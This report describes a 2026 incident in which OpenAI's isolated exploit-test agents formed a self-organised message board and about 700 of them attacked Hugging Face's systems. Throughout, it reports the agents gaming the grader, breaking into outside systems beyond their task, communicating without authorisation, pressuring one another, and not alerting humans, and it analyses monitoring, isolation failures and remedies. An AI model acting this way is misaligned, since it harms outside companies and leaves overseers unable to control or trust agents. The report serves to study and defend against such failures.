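In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own isolated virtual computer, and intended each to work alone.

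Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Stuck agents searched for other routes and noticed traces of other agents in a shared service. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages were among the 198 (of 898) that none of its models had ever solved.

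One agent soon became a coordinator. It arrived about ten hours after the first message, with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts", the same problem that Anthropic's engineers had met, and began handing out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

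The agents also developed rules. One agent could own a shared resource, and others could call for a hold or veto an action. In one case, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier proposal before going ahead, and others ignored holds. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

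Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy", but its structure was looser than that of a company with one chief. Different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and the successor played only a secondary role. Many agents chose their own jobs from the lines of work on the board.

Leadership of this kind may not be unusual. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a post on LessWrong, notes that certain models also appoint themselves leader in AI Village, a project in which agents work together openly. The observation is informal, but it comes from a setting without impossible tasks or a break-in. Here the agents assigned jobs to each other, whereas researchers had assigned them in the experiments on agents with roles.

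### Goals that passed between agents

OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. In the last pattern, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began acquiring access and information that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective".

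In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused after reasoning that the user had asked it to attack the test program, not an outside company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority over the first, but OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

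The clearest evidence that goals spread comes from agents that gave up their own chance of success. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One agent agreed, then tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. A recruiter told it that its score was already lost, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent apparently went ahead.

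But most agents had their own reasons to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that graded the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
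| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help them with their existing goal of passing the test. The group mattered partly because it gave them the reason to think so. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they warned the others that the grader would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents therefore kept looking for a way around this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have. Shared errors can thus do harm among agents that act, as well as among critics.

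Training may also have prepared the agents to cooperate. OpenAI had trained the internal research model that drove most of the activity to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents without the collaboration tool improvised their own communication channels, which OpenAI believes began as a generalisation from training with the tool. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A model that has learned to collaborate may therefore seek out other agents even when a designer runs it as a unitary agent.

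### The agents that held back

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task's scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

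Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that came across another agent's activity on Hugging Face, concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to stay out of it entirely. A second agent took part but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. It kept using access that it had obtained illegitimately.

A veto stopped one action completely. An agent had found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. An agent that refused to join removed only one participant out of hundreds, whereas the veto stopped another agent from acting. But the rule worked only because that agent chose to ask and then to obey. The agents that enforced the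 rule were themselves attacking Hugging Face.

In the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, but none where an agent tried to. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead. According to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, agents in AI Village always have the address of a human helpdesk in their prompts, whereas OpenAI's agents had no instructions or means to contact the researchers. Nobody has tested whether such an address would have made a difference here, but designers could easily add one.

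### The design and the system that ran

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that completely separate agents had formed large teams. She had expected to find a few separate escapes, sub-agents of a single agent, or a test designed for several agents. OpenAI had designed many unitary agents, but some of them operated as an organisation that nobody had designed.

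| | The design | The system in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | One task for each agent | Each agent's task, and a shared aim of passing impossible tasks |
| The plan | In each agent's own reasoning | Spread over assignments, messages and shared files |
| The power to act | Each agent's own tools | Also the tools and access that agents gave each other |
| What a person has to read | One transcript for each agent | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
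| What happens when a run ends | Work on that task stops | Another agent can continue the work |

The isolation was supposed to be enforced, not just requested in a prompt. But a separation is enforced only if it covers every route by which one part can affect another, including services that designers added for other purposes. Likewise, in build B, if the planner and critic could both write to one file store, the planner might influence the critic through it, and the critic's approval would no longer be an independent check.

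A claim that a system is safe because its parts are separate therefore needs evidence from the running system. Testers could, for example, give one agent a harmless invented fact and check whether it appears in another agent's reasoning. They should repeat such tests whenever the model changes, since a boundary that held for one model may not hold for a more persistent one.

OpenAI had evidence of the actual architecture before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff linked an alert to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase the board. The company resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents started a new board the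 next day, since erasing the old messages had not changed their tendency to look for each other.

The incident shows that communication can add to what agents can do. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved results that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, because its members pooled their discoveries and took risks for each other. They are judging from the transcripts, because nobody ran the same test with communication truly blocked. The incident doesn't show that multi-agent systems are more dangerous than unitary agents, because OpenAI hadn't chosen a multi-agent system for this test.

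### How far the evidence reaches

All of this happened at one developer, OpenAI. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking a test of hacking ability in which some safeguards were deliberately switched off, some tasks were impossible, and some agents had enough budget to run for days. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems can fall to less than 1% of its original level when it runs with the scaffold (the program around the model) and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. If that holds up, the scaffold and system prompt together make a very large difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

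Two of the three outside investigators were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted computing credits.

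Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the internal model, and they relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They also acknowledge that knowing they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The 1,200 agents amount to one case rather than 1,200 independent trials, because most of them joined a board that already existed. One case is enough to show that isolated agents can organise themselves, but not to estimate how likely this is in another system.

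### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use and training of the internal model and of models derived from it. Its technical report of 26 August describes further changes, some of them to the architecture and some still in progress. High-risk agents must now run in more strongly isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these agents share. It is also developing tools that would let staff stop every run of a given test or type of agent at once, because stopping a single run can leave others to continue its work.

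OpenAI also plans more training and testing on interactions between agents, to make an agent harder to manipulate through channels it can't verify. It is defining unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as a reason to alert senior staff. Staff would then have to watch for differences between the system's actual architecture and its intended one.

OpenAI is extending its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, so that result is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. The monitor also requires the model's reasoning to be readable, which is less certain with GPT-6 Astra.

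The staff who noticed the message board in June let the test continue, so better detection alone wouldn't have been enough. Under the new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.
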